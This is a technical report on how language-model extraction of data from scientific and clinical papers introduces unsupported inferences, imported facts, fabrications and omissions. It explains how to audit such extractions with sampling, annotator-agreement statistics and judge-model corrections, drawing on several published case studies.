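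In *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025), Wang, Raj and colleagues extracted data on 396 alloys from 100 papers. One paper gave 165 MPa as the strength of the base metal and 244.3 MPa as the contribution of small particles inside it. The model added the two and entered the sum, 409 MPa, as an experimental result. The arithmetic is right, but it relies on a theory that the contributions simply add up, and a test of the alloy could give a different figure.

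Wang and colleagues point out that users can filter out bad inferences by discarding values the model marked as inferred. That wouldn't remove a calculated strength that the model presented as a measurement.

The primer 27F is a short piece of DNA that laboratories use to copy a bacterial gene. Its name is a sound basis for inferring the sequence but doesn't fully determine it, because at least two versions are in use, and they differ in the twelfth letter. The expert should get a narrow question, such as "Which version of 27F did this study use?" The answer may be in a supplementary file. If it isn't, the record should keep the name and leave the sequence empty.

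For an assisted inference, a reviewer can check the stored premise, but the model may not have used that premise to arrive at the value. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) makes this point about the premises its own system generates.

Values in the separate column should come from a software lookup in a database or handbook, not from the model's memory. The review *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* (2026) warns that models can make up chemical registry numbers and references, so a citation supplied by the model isn't enough. The column should also record the source's version or date. Outside values shouldn't count towards extraction accuracy, which is why He and colleagues kept them as auxiliary information.

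### How often unsupported values are true

*Ghost Entities*, a small benchmark from the company Scidonia, reports how often three models extracted items from eight documents without support in the phrases the models cited. For relationships, such as who wrote which paper, the rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.4, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

GPT-5.4 extracted 231 relationships from a single Wikipedia article about language models, and 169 of them were unsupported. Many of these linked an author to a paper when the cited phrase contained only the paper's title. Scidonia looked up some of the flagged relationships and found that most were true. Of the six it lists, four were true, one was partly true and one was unconfirmed.

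Scidonia concludes that the model added the authors from memory, but the model may have read their names elsewhere in the article. Scidonia's companion post, *Which LLM Finds People Best?*, notes that the people extracted in error were most often authors named in the document's citations. Some of Claude's flagged items, such as *South Park*, also appeared in the article but not in the cited phrase. Such items should be kept and their spans corrected. Rerunning the extraction with the names removed from the article would show which ones came from memory.

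In a second pass, a model checked each relationship against its cited phrases, which cut GPT-5.4's rate from 11.5% to 0.2%. But Scidonia measured the rate in nearly the same way, by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each item with its cited phrases, so the 0.2% may show mainly that the two checks agreed.

The second pass may also have reduced recall by deleting correct items. Scidonia argues that it shouldn't reduce recall because it adds nothing, but that argument doesn't account for deletions. When Scidonia applied the same method to people's names, the share of Gemini's names rated as exact matches fell from 91.4% to 88.7%. Either the second pass removed many correct names or the judge's ratings changed between runs.

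The benchmark has only eight documents and no human reference labels, so it can't establish a general error rate or rank the models reliably. It shows that one document full of citations can produce a large share of the errors, which is a reason to check the error rate for each document as well as the average.

A much larger study suggests that unsupported relationships aren't always mostly true. *GraphMERT* (2025) tested relationships that Qwen3-32B had extracted from abstracts about diabetes. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accepting relationships that were generally true, as well as those the passage supported, raised the acceptance rate from 40.2% to 48.1%. Most of the relationships rejected at first therefore had a fault other than lacking support in the passage. One gave "urban area" as the part of the body where diabetes occurs.

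The results also depended on which model was the judge. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the more generous instructions lowered the rejection rate from 41.7% to 30.2%, but also lowered the acceptance rate from 49.1% to 44.3%, because the model more often gave no clear verdict.

### How a true fact can damage a dataset

A fact that is true in general can be wrong for a particular patient or sample. Hospital staff can make this error too. Badawy and colleagues studied the recorded respiratory rates of 36,966 hospitalised adults and concluded that staff often wrote 18 or 20 breaths per minute to mean "normal". The recorded rates varied little even among patients who were about to enter intensive care with respiratory failure.

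Filling in a typical value is most misleading when the patient is ill. In *The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements*, family doctors identified 86% of patients with fast breathing when they counted breaths, but only 43% when they estimated the rate. The groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain. A model that enters 18 whenever a note gives no respiratory rate would likewise make some very sick patients look well.

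Imported values also hide what researchers failed to report. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) found that papers on concrete often leave out data. Filling those gaps in a database would make the papers look more complete than they are, and readers couldn't tell which measurements still needed to be done.

Misattribution can hide gaps in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that when a paper described some samples fully and others only partly, the model sometimes assigned values from the fully described samples to the partly described ones.

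The effect on an analysis is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that ten papers each report the band gap of a rutile film, in electronvolts:

> 2.91, 2.96, 3.00, 3.03, 3.05, 3.07, 3.09, 3.12, 3.16, 3.21

A model misses four of them (2.91, 3.07, 3.12 and 3.21) and enters the textbook value of 3.00 for each. The table compares the resulting dataset with the full set of measurements and with a dataset that leaves the four fields empty. The standard deviation measures how spread out the values are.

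| Dataset | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten measurements | 3.06 | 0.091 | 3.00–3.12 |
| Six measurements, four empty fields | 3.05 | 0.070 | 2.97–3.12 |
| Six measurements, four textbook values | 3.03 | 0.058 | 2.99–3.07 |

The textbook values pull the mean towards 3.00. The size of the shift is:

> shift = (number replaced ÷ total) × (textbook value − mean of the replaced values)

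The four lost measurements have a mean of 3.0775, so the shift is 0.4 × (3.00 − 3.0775), or −0.031 eV.

The change in the interval is worse. Losing four measurements should make the estimate less certain, and leaving the fields empty does widen the interval. Filling them with textbook values makes it much narrower than the interval from all ten real measurements. A textbook value far from the measured ones can instead widen the spread, but the interval would still be wrong because the analysis would count four copies of a known figure as new experiments.

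If someone then used the dataset to test the textbook figure, the four copies would count as evidence for it. *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* describes how this can also happen inside an AI system, when an unsupported fact enters a database that a model later searches. The model may then retrieve the fact as apparent evidence.

### When outside facts are useful

Outside knowledge makes records easier to search. A search for patients who take biguanides should find the man in the example note, although the note mentions only metformin. Outside knowledge also matters in treatment. Metformin can be dangerous for people with very poor kidney function, and software that warns doctors about this has to compare the patient's eGFR with a limit that the note doesn't contain.

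But the patient's record doesn't need to store that limit. In 2016, the FDA replaced its creatinine limits for metformin with limits based on eGFR. If a system looks up the current limit when it needs it, such a change doesn't leave thousands of records with an outdated one.

Materials databases often need complete rows because many machine-learning methods can't handle empty fields. A model can fill some of the gaps by calculating missing values from others in the same paper. *From Papers to Property Tables* describes a system that extracts up to 37 fields for each experiment on how metals break under shock. If a paper leaves out a metal's stiffness but reports its density and two sound speeds, the model calculates the stiffness with a standard formula. In a test on 30 papers, 92.0% of the calculated values were correct, compared with 94.9% of those taken directly from text and tables.

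These calculations are assisted inferences, so they still reflect what the researchers measured. Anyone training a model on the data should be able to leave out handbook values, which don't reflect those measurements.

### Flagging a suspected error in the document

Outside knowledge can also expose an author's mistake. *Improving respiratory rate accuracy* (2019) describes a hospital unit that gave staff timers and retrained them to measure breathing. The abstract gives the median rate afterwards as 14, with an interquartile range of 15 to 20, but a median can't fall outside the interquartile range.

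Those numbers can't all be right. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the measurements, and the median is the middle one, so it can't be below 15. A system could record the problem like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| **Value as written** | 14 (IQR 15–20) |
| **Status** | Stated |
| **Flag** | Possible error in the source |
| **Reason** | The median is below the interquartile range. |
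| **Knowledge used** | Definitions of the median and interquartile range |
| **Suggested correction** | None |
| **Expert's decision** | Pending |

The suggested correction is blank because the mistake could be in the 14 or the 15. A model that changed the median to 16 would produce a consistent record with no evidence for the new number. An expert can check the tables in the full article or write to its authors. If they find the right figure, they should add it as a separate entry with its source and leave the original unchanged.

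Other errors leave no sign in the document. For example, if someone mistypes a creatinine of 1.1 as 1.4, the value still looks plausible for a 62-year-old man. Only a second source, such as the laboratory's own system, could reveal the mistake.

A paper sometimes provides that second source itself. When the system in *From Papers to Property Tables* finds a value in the text and can also calculate it from other reported numbers, it compares the two. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it logs both for a person to review. The model may have misread the paper, or the paper may contain an error, so the system shouldn't choose between them automatically.

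Flags will sometimes be wrong, particularly for surprising but true results. The document's value should therefore stay in the database, and analysts can compare results with and without the flagged values.

### What plausibility checks can catch

*TRIAGE* (2026) separates three questions about an extracted relationship: whether the source supports it, whether it follows the rules of the ontology, and whether it contradicts other facts. The answer to one doesn't settle the others, as the table shows.

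| Check | Bad value that it catches | Plausible import that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A band gap of 325 eV | A band gap of 3.0 eV from a handbook |
| Ontology | "Urban area" as a part of the body | Type 2 diabetes as the reason for taking metformin |
| Physical law | Two sound speeds that can't both be right | Two sound speeds from the same handbook |
| Sequence rule | A DNA sequence containing the letter J | The standard sequence of a well-known primer |

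Range checks work best for large errors, such as a lost decimal point, and miss smaller ones. In one shock experiment, the model in *From Papers to Property Tables* read a speed from a graph as 48 m/s, although the paper's table gave 54 m/s. This error made a calculated stress about 10% too low, but both results would look normal.

A range that is too narrow rejects true values. The system's prompt gives 0.5 to 0.6 as the typical ratio between the two speeds of sound in a metal, but the ratio for lead is only about a third. A reviewer should therefore check values outside a typical range, while software can reject physically impossible ones.

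Physical laws provide those firmer limits. The system uses this formula:

> bulk sound speed = √(longitudinal speed² − 4/3 × shear speed²)

A material's bulk sound speed is the square root of its longitudinal speed squared minus 4/3 of its shear speed squared. With a longitudinal speed of 6.37 km/s and a shear speed of 3.1 km/s, it is about 5.3 km/s. If the model enters 5.9 km/s for the shear speed, the number under the square root is negative, so at least one value must be wrong. But if the model supplies both speeds from handbook values in its training data, they will pass this check because they agree with each other. Such values may pass more often than real measurements, which contain experimental error.

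An ontology can restrict which kinds of things a relationship connects, such as a disease and a part of the body. Software should apply these restrictions directly where possible, because models check them unreliably. *GraphMERT* reports a test of models on 28,533 relationships from established medical vocabularies. Qwen3-32B rated only 53.4% of them valid, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 82.5%, so a filter based on Qwen3-32B's ratings would have removed many of the reference relationships.

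### Rules for DNA sequences

DNA sequences are a good test of such rules because the alphabet is small and a single wrong letter can matter. In *Efficient and Verified Extraction of the Research Data Using LLM*, Serdiukov, Dragvelis and colleagues (2025) compared how well nine models extracted probes, short pieces of DNA that attach to a matching sequence. They used ten real articles and an artificial one that contained 100 probes.

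Most of the wrong sequences were real probes with letters missing or changed, and fewer were completely invented. All the models had trouble with lower-case sequences and with shorthand for repeated letters.

Serdiukov and colleagues then built an extraction system based on Qwen models. It checked that each record had the right format, that the sequence contained only permitted letters and patterns, and that at least 90% of the sequence could be verified in the article. The system extracted about 1,500 sequences, of which 210 passed the initial filters and 208 passed all the checks.

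The checks removed a lot of bad output, but they also removed sequences that software could have repaired. Serdiukov and colleagues estimate that matching the rejected text to real sequences in the article could raise the share of probes extracted correctly to about 82%. Any repaired sequence should be copied from the article, since a model asked to fix one might complete it from memory.

They also conclude from the rejections that models produce either correct sequences or nonsense. This is hard to reconcile with the many near misses in their comparison of models. A near miss can consist entirely of permitted letters, and it may pass the 90% rule.

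Suppose an article gives the 27F primer as AGAGTTTGATCMTGGCTCAG, where M means that the twelfth letter can be A or C. A model instead outputs the other common version from its training data, AGAGTTTGATCCTGGCTCAG. Every letter is valid, the sequence belongs to a real primer, and 19 of its 20 letters match the article, so a 90% similarity threshold would accept it. An exact comparison that ignores spaces, line breaks and capitalisation would reject it.

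## Measuring how often each kind of error occurs

A DNA sequence with one wrong letter can pass every automatic check, so it won't show up in the system's own error counts. People have to compare a sample of records with the source documents to find out how many such values reach the database. The rate they report depends on what they count as an error.

### One sample, three error rates

Suppose a team draws 300 values at random from its database and sorts them into classes by hand. The last three columns show how many values in each class count as errors under each of three tests.

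| Class | Values | Is the value true? | Does the document support it in a permitted way? | Does the document state it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated value | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound assisted inference | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Unsound assisted inference | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| True imported fact | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Fabrication | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Error rate** | | **5%** | **10%** | **20%** |
| **95% interval** | | 3.1–8.1% | 7.1–13.9% | 15.9–24.9% |

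The example assumes that all stated values are true and all unsound inferences are false. It also contains no misattributed values, which would need their own row.

The 10% figure is the relevant one for most extraction projects, and the 20% figure suits a project that bans inference. Accepting clinical inference made an even bigger difference in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, cutting the rate to about a quarter of its original value.

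A team can't tell what to fix from the rate alone, even when the rate is right. A second system with 30 fabrications and no other errors would also have a rate of 10%, but its database would contain twice as many false values. The team could move the first system's true imports to a separate column with a proper source, and would need better rules for its unsound inferences. It would have to delete the second system's fabrications.

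The error rate also depends on the denominator. Six fabrications in 300 values is a rate of 2%, but if those values came from 30 documents, it is one fabrication for every five documents. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read Indian prescriptions, reports both a count per run and a share of the values entered. It also ranks invented clinical values as more serious than invented administrative details. Its definition of hallucination exempts one field, the active ingredient, because the model has to infer it. Inferred values like this still need to be checked for correctness.

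### Labelling support and truth separately

The classes in the table follow from three questions that an annotator can answer for each value:

1. Which words in the document support the value, and do they concern the right subject, date and condition?
2. If those words don't state the value, does one of the project's written rules lead from them to it?
3. Does a source outside the document confirm the value?

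The first two answers give a label for support, and the third gives a label for truth. The third question needs a "can't tell" option, because there is often no second source for what happened to one patient or one sample.

Using existing records as the reference can mix up the two labels. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) compared models' answers with labels from hospital staff who had read both stroke reports and separate clinical tables. Some labels therefore contained facts missing from the reports, and some reports contained facts that nobody had labelled. When a label contains a fact missing from the report, the scoring penalizes a model for correctly leaving the field empty and rewards it for guessing the fact.

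Annotators need training in the subject and written rules for what they may infer. In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026), two nurses and two neurologists decided together whether patients' notes showed diarrhoea linked to a drug, but they had no written threshold for how severe it had to be. Differences over that threshold dominated the study's error analysis. Because nobody had first labelled the notes independently, there was no way to calculate how often the experts agreed.

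Disagreement between independent annotators can show where a rule is missing. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026), annotators recording why police had stopped someone disagreed about whether erratic driving meant suspected intoxication or a traffic violation. Different models also gave conflicting answers. The remedy was a more explicit rule, because a better model would still have lacked information about which answer the researchers wanted.

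*CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a protocol for a prostate cancer study, describes a sound procedure for settling disagreements. Two clinically trained annotators independently review the charts of at least 200 patients. For a subset of 50 patients, a third reviewer decides the disputed values from the source documents, without seeing the model's answer or the first two annotators' labels.

### What doctors found in 13,744 judgements

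Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) counted errors by class in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*. They turned 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables, using simple rules where possible and language models elsewhere. Three doctors then compared samples of the models' output with the original text. Checking answers is faster than filling in the fields from scratch, but a reviewer who sees a plausible answer may accept it too easily.

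| Doctors' label | Number of judgements |
|---|---|
| Omission | 231 |
| Wrong attribute, such as a dose or category | 157 |
| Altered meaning | 42 |
| Fabrication | 14 |
| Wrong boundaries of a passage | 10 |
| Ambiguous | 992 |

Omissions were about 16 times as common as fabrications. A study that counted only invented values would have missed most of the errors.

One of the fabrications came from a patient history that listed "Stents x2". The model entered "Coronary Artery Stents", although the note doesn't say where the stents are. Doctors also put stents in leg arteries, bile ducts and ureters. In this report's terms, the entry is an unsound assisted inference, because it starts from real words in the note but adds a location they don't support. The study has no class for inference, so its count of fabrications includes this entry along with any that had no basis in the text.

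The ambiguous labels made up 24.2% of the judgements on discharge medications, partly because one doctor routinely used the label when a note omitted a drug's strength. The reported accuracy of 97.2% excludes these cases. Counting them all as errors would lower it to about 74%, but that would be too harsh, since the annotators agreed that the model had extracted everything the text contained. Readers still need to know how many cases were excluded to interpret the 97.2%.

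Accuracy also depends on whether items or whole records are counted. The doctors judged 95.2% of the items in patients' medical histories to be correct, but only 72.8% of the complete histories, because one wrong item makes the whole history count as wrong.

### Looking for omissions in empty fields

A sample of filled fields can't contain an omission, so a team also has to sample empty ones. Suppose the documents behind the 300 values also have 700 empty fields. Annotators check 200 of these and find that the document states a value for 10, or 5%. That suggests about 35 omissions among the 700. The system would then have found 240 of about 275 stated values, or 87%.

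The sample contained only 10 omissions, so the 700 could plausibly contain from 19 to 63, which would put the share found between 79% and 93%.

Empty fields can be much less reliable than filled ones. In Sharma's physics audit, even the best configuration was right only 47.0% of the time when it marked a setting as unreported.

Omissions are harder to label in free text than in a fixed record, where the annotator only has to decide whether the document gives a particular value. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians judged how a doctor's summary reflected each of 300 sentences from patients' notes. Their agreement was 0.647 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and GPT-5-mini's agreement with each clinician was below 0.5.

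### How far annotators agree

Suppose two annotators independently label the 300 values as supported or unsupported:

| | Second annotator: supported | Second annotator: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: supported** | 258 | 12 |
| **First annotator: unsupported** | 12 | 18 |

They agree on 276 values, or 92%. But each accepts 90% of the values, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. Two common statistics, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, adjust for this with the same formula:

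> coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and AC1 estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa multiplies the annotators' rates for each label and adds the products, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. With two labels, AC1 uses 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. For the same labels, kappa is therefore 0.56 and AC1 is 0.90.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses the "kappa paradox", in which kappa is low despite high agreement because one label is much more common than the other. The problem is common in this field because most extracted values are correct, so many studies use AC1 instead.

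The labels usually given to these scores can mislead. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that a standard scale for kappa labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect", and that its inventors acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1 at all.

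Of the 42 values in the example that at least one annotator rejected, both rejected only 18. This disagreement is the most worrying feature of the example, but neither coefficient shows it. Readers can see it when a study publishes all four counts.

### How many values to label

Schwethelm and colleagues chose their sample size with a standard formula:

> n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z is again 1.96. They expected an accuracy of 80% and accepted a margin of 6 percentage points, which gives 171 cases for each section of the summaries.

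A margin of 6 points is too wide for an error that affects 2% of values. Measuring that rate to within 1 point takes about 750 values. Six of the 300 sampled values were fabrications, which gives an interval of 0.9% to 4.3%, so the true rate could be less than half or more than double the 2% estimate.

For very rare errors, a more realistic aim is to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

> n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

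To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 1% of values at least once, a team needs to check 299 values. For an error that occurs in 0.1% of values, it needs to check about 3,000. If a team checks 300 values and finds no fabrications, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

These figures assume independent values, but one badly converted table can spoil ten values at once. A common adjustment is:

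> effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of values from each document, and r measures the similarity of errors within a document. For 300 values from 30 papers and an r of 0.1, the effective size is 300 ÷ 1.9, or about 158. More documents with fewer values from each would give a better estimate for the same work.

Schwethelm and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for accuracy by resampling whole cases. They drew 171 cases at random from the 171 in the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculated the accuracy. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

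### Sampling the suspicious values more heavily

A team can find more errors by checking a larger share of the values that look doubtful, but it then needs to correct for this when estimating the error rate. Suppose a database has 10,000 values, of which 1,000 failed a quotation search. Annotators check 150 values that failed and 150 that passed, and find 45 fabrications in the first group and one in the second.

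The 46 fabrications are 15.3% of the sample, but this overstates the rate in the database because values that failed the search make up half the sample and only a tenth of the database. Weighting each group by its share of the database gives 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.67%, or 3.6%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the values that passed the search, where the sample contained only one fabrication and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.7%.

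Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this kind of sampling on exam questions, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. The method works even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because the confidence is used only to form the groups. The error does depend on how the labels are divided among the groups. With 200 labels, the accuracy estimate was typically off by 2.46 points when each group's share of the labels matched its size, and by 4.56 points when every group got the same number.

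A judge model can check far more values than people can, but the share it rejects is a biased estimate of the error rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct it with a formula originally for screening tests:

> true accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct values that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong values that it rejects. Suppose these are 90% and 70%. In the 300-value example, 90% of the values have permitted support, so the judge would accept 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%, of them all. The raw error rate would be the remaining 16%, although the true rate is 10%. The formula gives (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 90%, which is the true accuracy.

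People still have to label examples to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Choi and colleagues found that using a judge usually saves no human work. Only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with a judge would have needed fewer human labels than checking the model's answers directly, and none would have on questions with images.

In extraction, a judge may detect most fabrications but few true imports. If the labelled examples contain mainly fabrications, the measured specificity will be too high for a database with many true imports.

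### Substance use diagnoses in 919,783 notes

In *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction* (April 2026), Mahbub, Dams and colleagues tried to validate an extraction far too large to check by hand. The aim was to extract diagnoses of substance use disorder in 11 categories, such as alcohol and inhalants, from 919,783 notes on 178,467 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

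Billing codes record such diagnoses too, but they couldn't serve as reference labels. They miss many cases, partly because clinicians avoid a diagnosis that carries stigma.

The team prompted Llama 3.1 8B to extract only what each note stated, without inference or normalisation. They used 923 expert-labelled notes to choose the prompt. Adding worked examples slightly lowered the score, while telling the model to reason in steps raised the exact-match F1 from 0.82 to 0.86.

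With 11 categories for each note, the model could have returned about 10.1 million diagnoses. It returned 622,551, and software then applied two filters.

| Stage | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | | 622,551 |
| Phrase rules | 81,368 | 541,183 |
| Similarity check | 9,457 | 531,726 |

Together the filters removed 14.59% of the extractions.

An extraction passed the first filter only if it contained at least one phrase from an approved list, such as "disorder", "mild" or the name of a substance, and none from a second list, which included "history", "denies", "rule out" and "patch". These phrase rules target text that may really be in the note but doesn't give a current diagnosis, such as a past problem, a denial, a suspicion or a prescription for nicotine patches, so most of the errors they catch concern date, negation or certainty.

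Such rules also remove some correct diagnoses. "Alcohol use disorder, severe, discussed treatment" would fail twice, because "discuss" and "treat" are both on the second list. Mahbub and colleagues accepted this because they considered a false diagnosis more harmful than a missing one. But they didn't measure how many of the removed extractions were correct, so 14.59% is not an error rate.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found that only 284 of 606 automatic flags on answers to medical questions were true hallucinations. Another 235 were the checker's own mistakes.

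**Embedding similarity.** The second filter looked for extractions with no basis in the note. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with related meanings have similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, a and b:

> similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. The lists (3, 4) and (5, 0) have a similarity of 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60.

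Software compared each extraction with every passage of the same length in the note and kept the highest similarity score. It removed any extraction that scored below 0.65.

Unlike a text search, this check can accept a paraphrase. But it measures only whether two texts are related, not whether one supports the other. "No alcohol use disorder" and "alcohol use disorder" usually have similar embeddings, so the check often fails to catch a missed negation.

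The team tried thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70. The counts for rare substances were stable across this range, but the number of alcohol extractions removed rose from 972 to 2,270, so the team's description of the counts as stable does not hold for alcohol.

### Why near-empty notes produced diagnoses

The similarity check removed an unusually large share of the diagnoses involving caffeine, hallucinogens and inhalants. The team read some of these cases and found that most came from notes with almost no content, such as "consult completed" or "see admission note". For these notes, the model invented diagnoses in every category.

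Mahbub and colleagues attribute this to the lack of clinical context. The model probably filled the fields with text that resembled the question because the prompt mentioned particular disorders and the note contained nothing else it could use. The ban on inference didn't prevent this.

A few hundred such notes can make the data for a rare diagnosis unreliable. The similarity check removed between 406 and 1,708 extractions in each category. The 1,708 removed for alcohol were less than 1% of the model's output. For inhalants, 425 of 1,332 extractions (32%) failed the check, and the phrase rules had already removed another 334. The average for the whole dataset does not show this difference between categories.

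Software could skip notes that are too short to contain a diagnosis or that only refer to another document. Any test set should still include some of these notes, because a sample of only long, informative notes would never expose the problem.

### What the judge and the expert checked

The remaining diagnoses agreed with the billing codes in 75.28% of encounters for alcohol and 99.91% for inhalants. The inhalant figure is weak evidence of accuracy because only 0.07% of patients had a code for inhalants, so a system that never reported them would have agreed with the codes about as often.

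A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, reviewed cases from 80,006 notes in which Llama had found a diagnosis but the encounter had no matching code. Measured against gpt-oss-20b's verdicts, Llama's F1 was 0.80 when partial matches counted. In most of its errors, Llama treated template text or a patient's own account as a diagnosis, or inferred a disorder from phrases such as "heavy drinker". Those inferences broke the rule against inference, and the filters let some of them through.

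One clinical psychologist reviewed 100 of these notes. For diagnoses without a matching code, the expert and the judge agreed 87.67% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.80. The AC1 was 0.91 when categories in which Llama had extracted nothing were included. Clinicians in the VeriFact study agreed with each other on single claims at a similar rate, 88.5%, though the tasks were different. Because only one expert reviewed the notes, we can't tell how often a second would have agreed.

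The expert was somewhat stricter than the judge. On the same 100 notes, Llama's F1 was 0.82 when scored by the judge and 0.78 when scored by the expert.

All 100 notes came from cases in which the text and the codes disagreed. This was a sensible place to look for errors, but the sample can't be used to estimate the error rate among the 531,726 diagnoses that passed the filters. A random sample of a few hundred of those diagnoses would have made that possible.

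### Why predicting later care isn't proof of support

The last test was whether the extracted diagnoses could predict which patients would attend specialist care for substance use in the following three months. About 29% of patients attended. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who attended above one who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50.

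Predictions from the extracted text had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.76 for billing codes and 0.84 for both together. The notes contain useful information that the codes lack. Part of the text's advantage over the codes may come from the format, since the codes entered the prediction as a yes or no for each substance, while the extracted text could also include severity.

For 7,014 patients whose only evidence of alcohol use disorder was in the text, the AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for codes. The AUC for codes had to be 0.50 because none of these patients had an alcohol code.

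Extracted diagnoses can improve a prediction even when the notes don't support them. Suppose 100 notes describe heavy drinking without diagnosing a disorder, and a model enters "alcohol use disorder" for all of them. If half of these patients later attend specialist care, compared with a fifth of other patients, the entries will help predict who attends, even though all 100 are unsupported.

A correct extraction can also make the prediction worse, as when a doctor clearly diagnoses a disorder in a patient who lives far from a clinic or refuses treatment. Mahbub and colleagues acknowledge that access to care and referral habits affect the outcome. Accurate prediction is useful evidence that a dataset as a whole contains real information, but it can't replace comparing individual values with the notes they came from.

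### Ten records from materials papers

A much smaller audit from June 2026 compared every value directly with its source. In *A General Pipeline for Digesting Scientific Literature*, Black (2026) used a language model to build a database of 233 samples of superconducting materials from 35 papers, then checked one ten-field record from each of ten papers.

Of the 100 fields, 41 contained a value. Black confirmed 40 of these and judged one ambiguous, because the model had apparently averaged 48 entries in a table. The other 59 fields were empty, and Black confirmed that the papers didn't report those quantities. The records also had a section for information that didn't fit any field, and 108 of its 110 items were correct.

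This result is encouraging, and the study also checked empty fields, which many larger studies don't do. But even if the ambiguous value counts as correct, finding no errors among 41 values is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. For the empty fields, the upper limit is about 5%. If the other records are similar, the database has roughly 950 filled fields of these ten kinds, and nearly 70 of them could be wrong.

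Errors that affect a whole paper, such as a table that the model consistently misreads, could be even more common. Finding no serious problems in ten papers is compatible with serious problems in up to 26% of papers.

Even these limits assume a random sample. Black chose the papers to cover different types of publication and to include several with many samples, so the audit is a harder test of misattribution but not a representative one. A language model also found the supporting text for each value before Black confirmed it, and there was no second annotator. The audit shows that the system can work well on varied papers, but it doesn't establish how often the system fails.

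### What to disclose

*CONTEXT-PCa* plans to release its prompts, model version, processing rules and validation results, which is a good start. A report on an extraction pipeline should disclose:

- the definition of each field, the inferences it permits, the full prompts and the exact version of each model
- how the team chose and converted the documents, and how many failed to process, counted separately from documents that had nothing to extract
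- how many values each automatic check removed, and how many of a hand-checked sample of those were correct
- how the team drew its sample, with the number of documents as well as the number of values, and how it weighted the results
- who labelled the sample, what written rules they followed, whether they saw the model's answers first, and how often they agreed before any discussion
- the number of stated values, sound and unsound inferences, true imports, fabrications, misattributions, omissions and ambiguous cases, with denominators and confidence intervals
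- results for each field and type of document, including near-empty ones
- the sensitivity and specificity of any judge model, measured on the project's own documents
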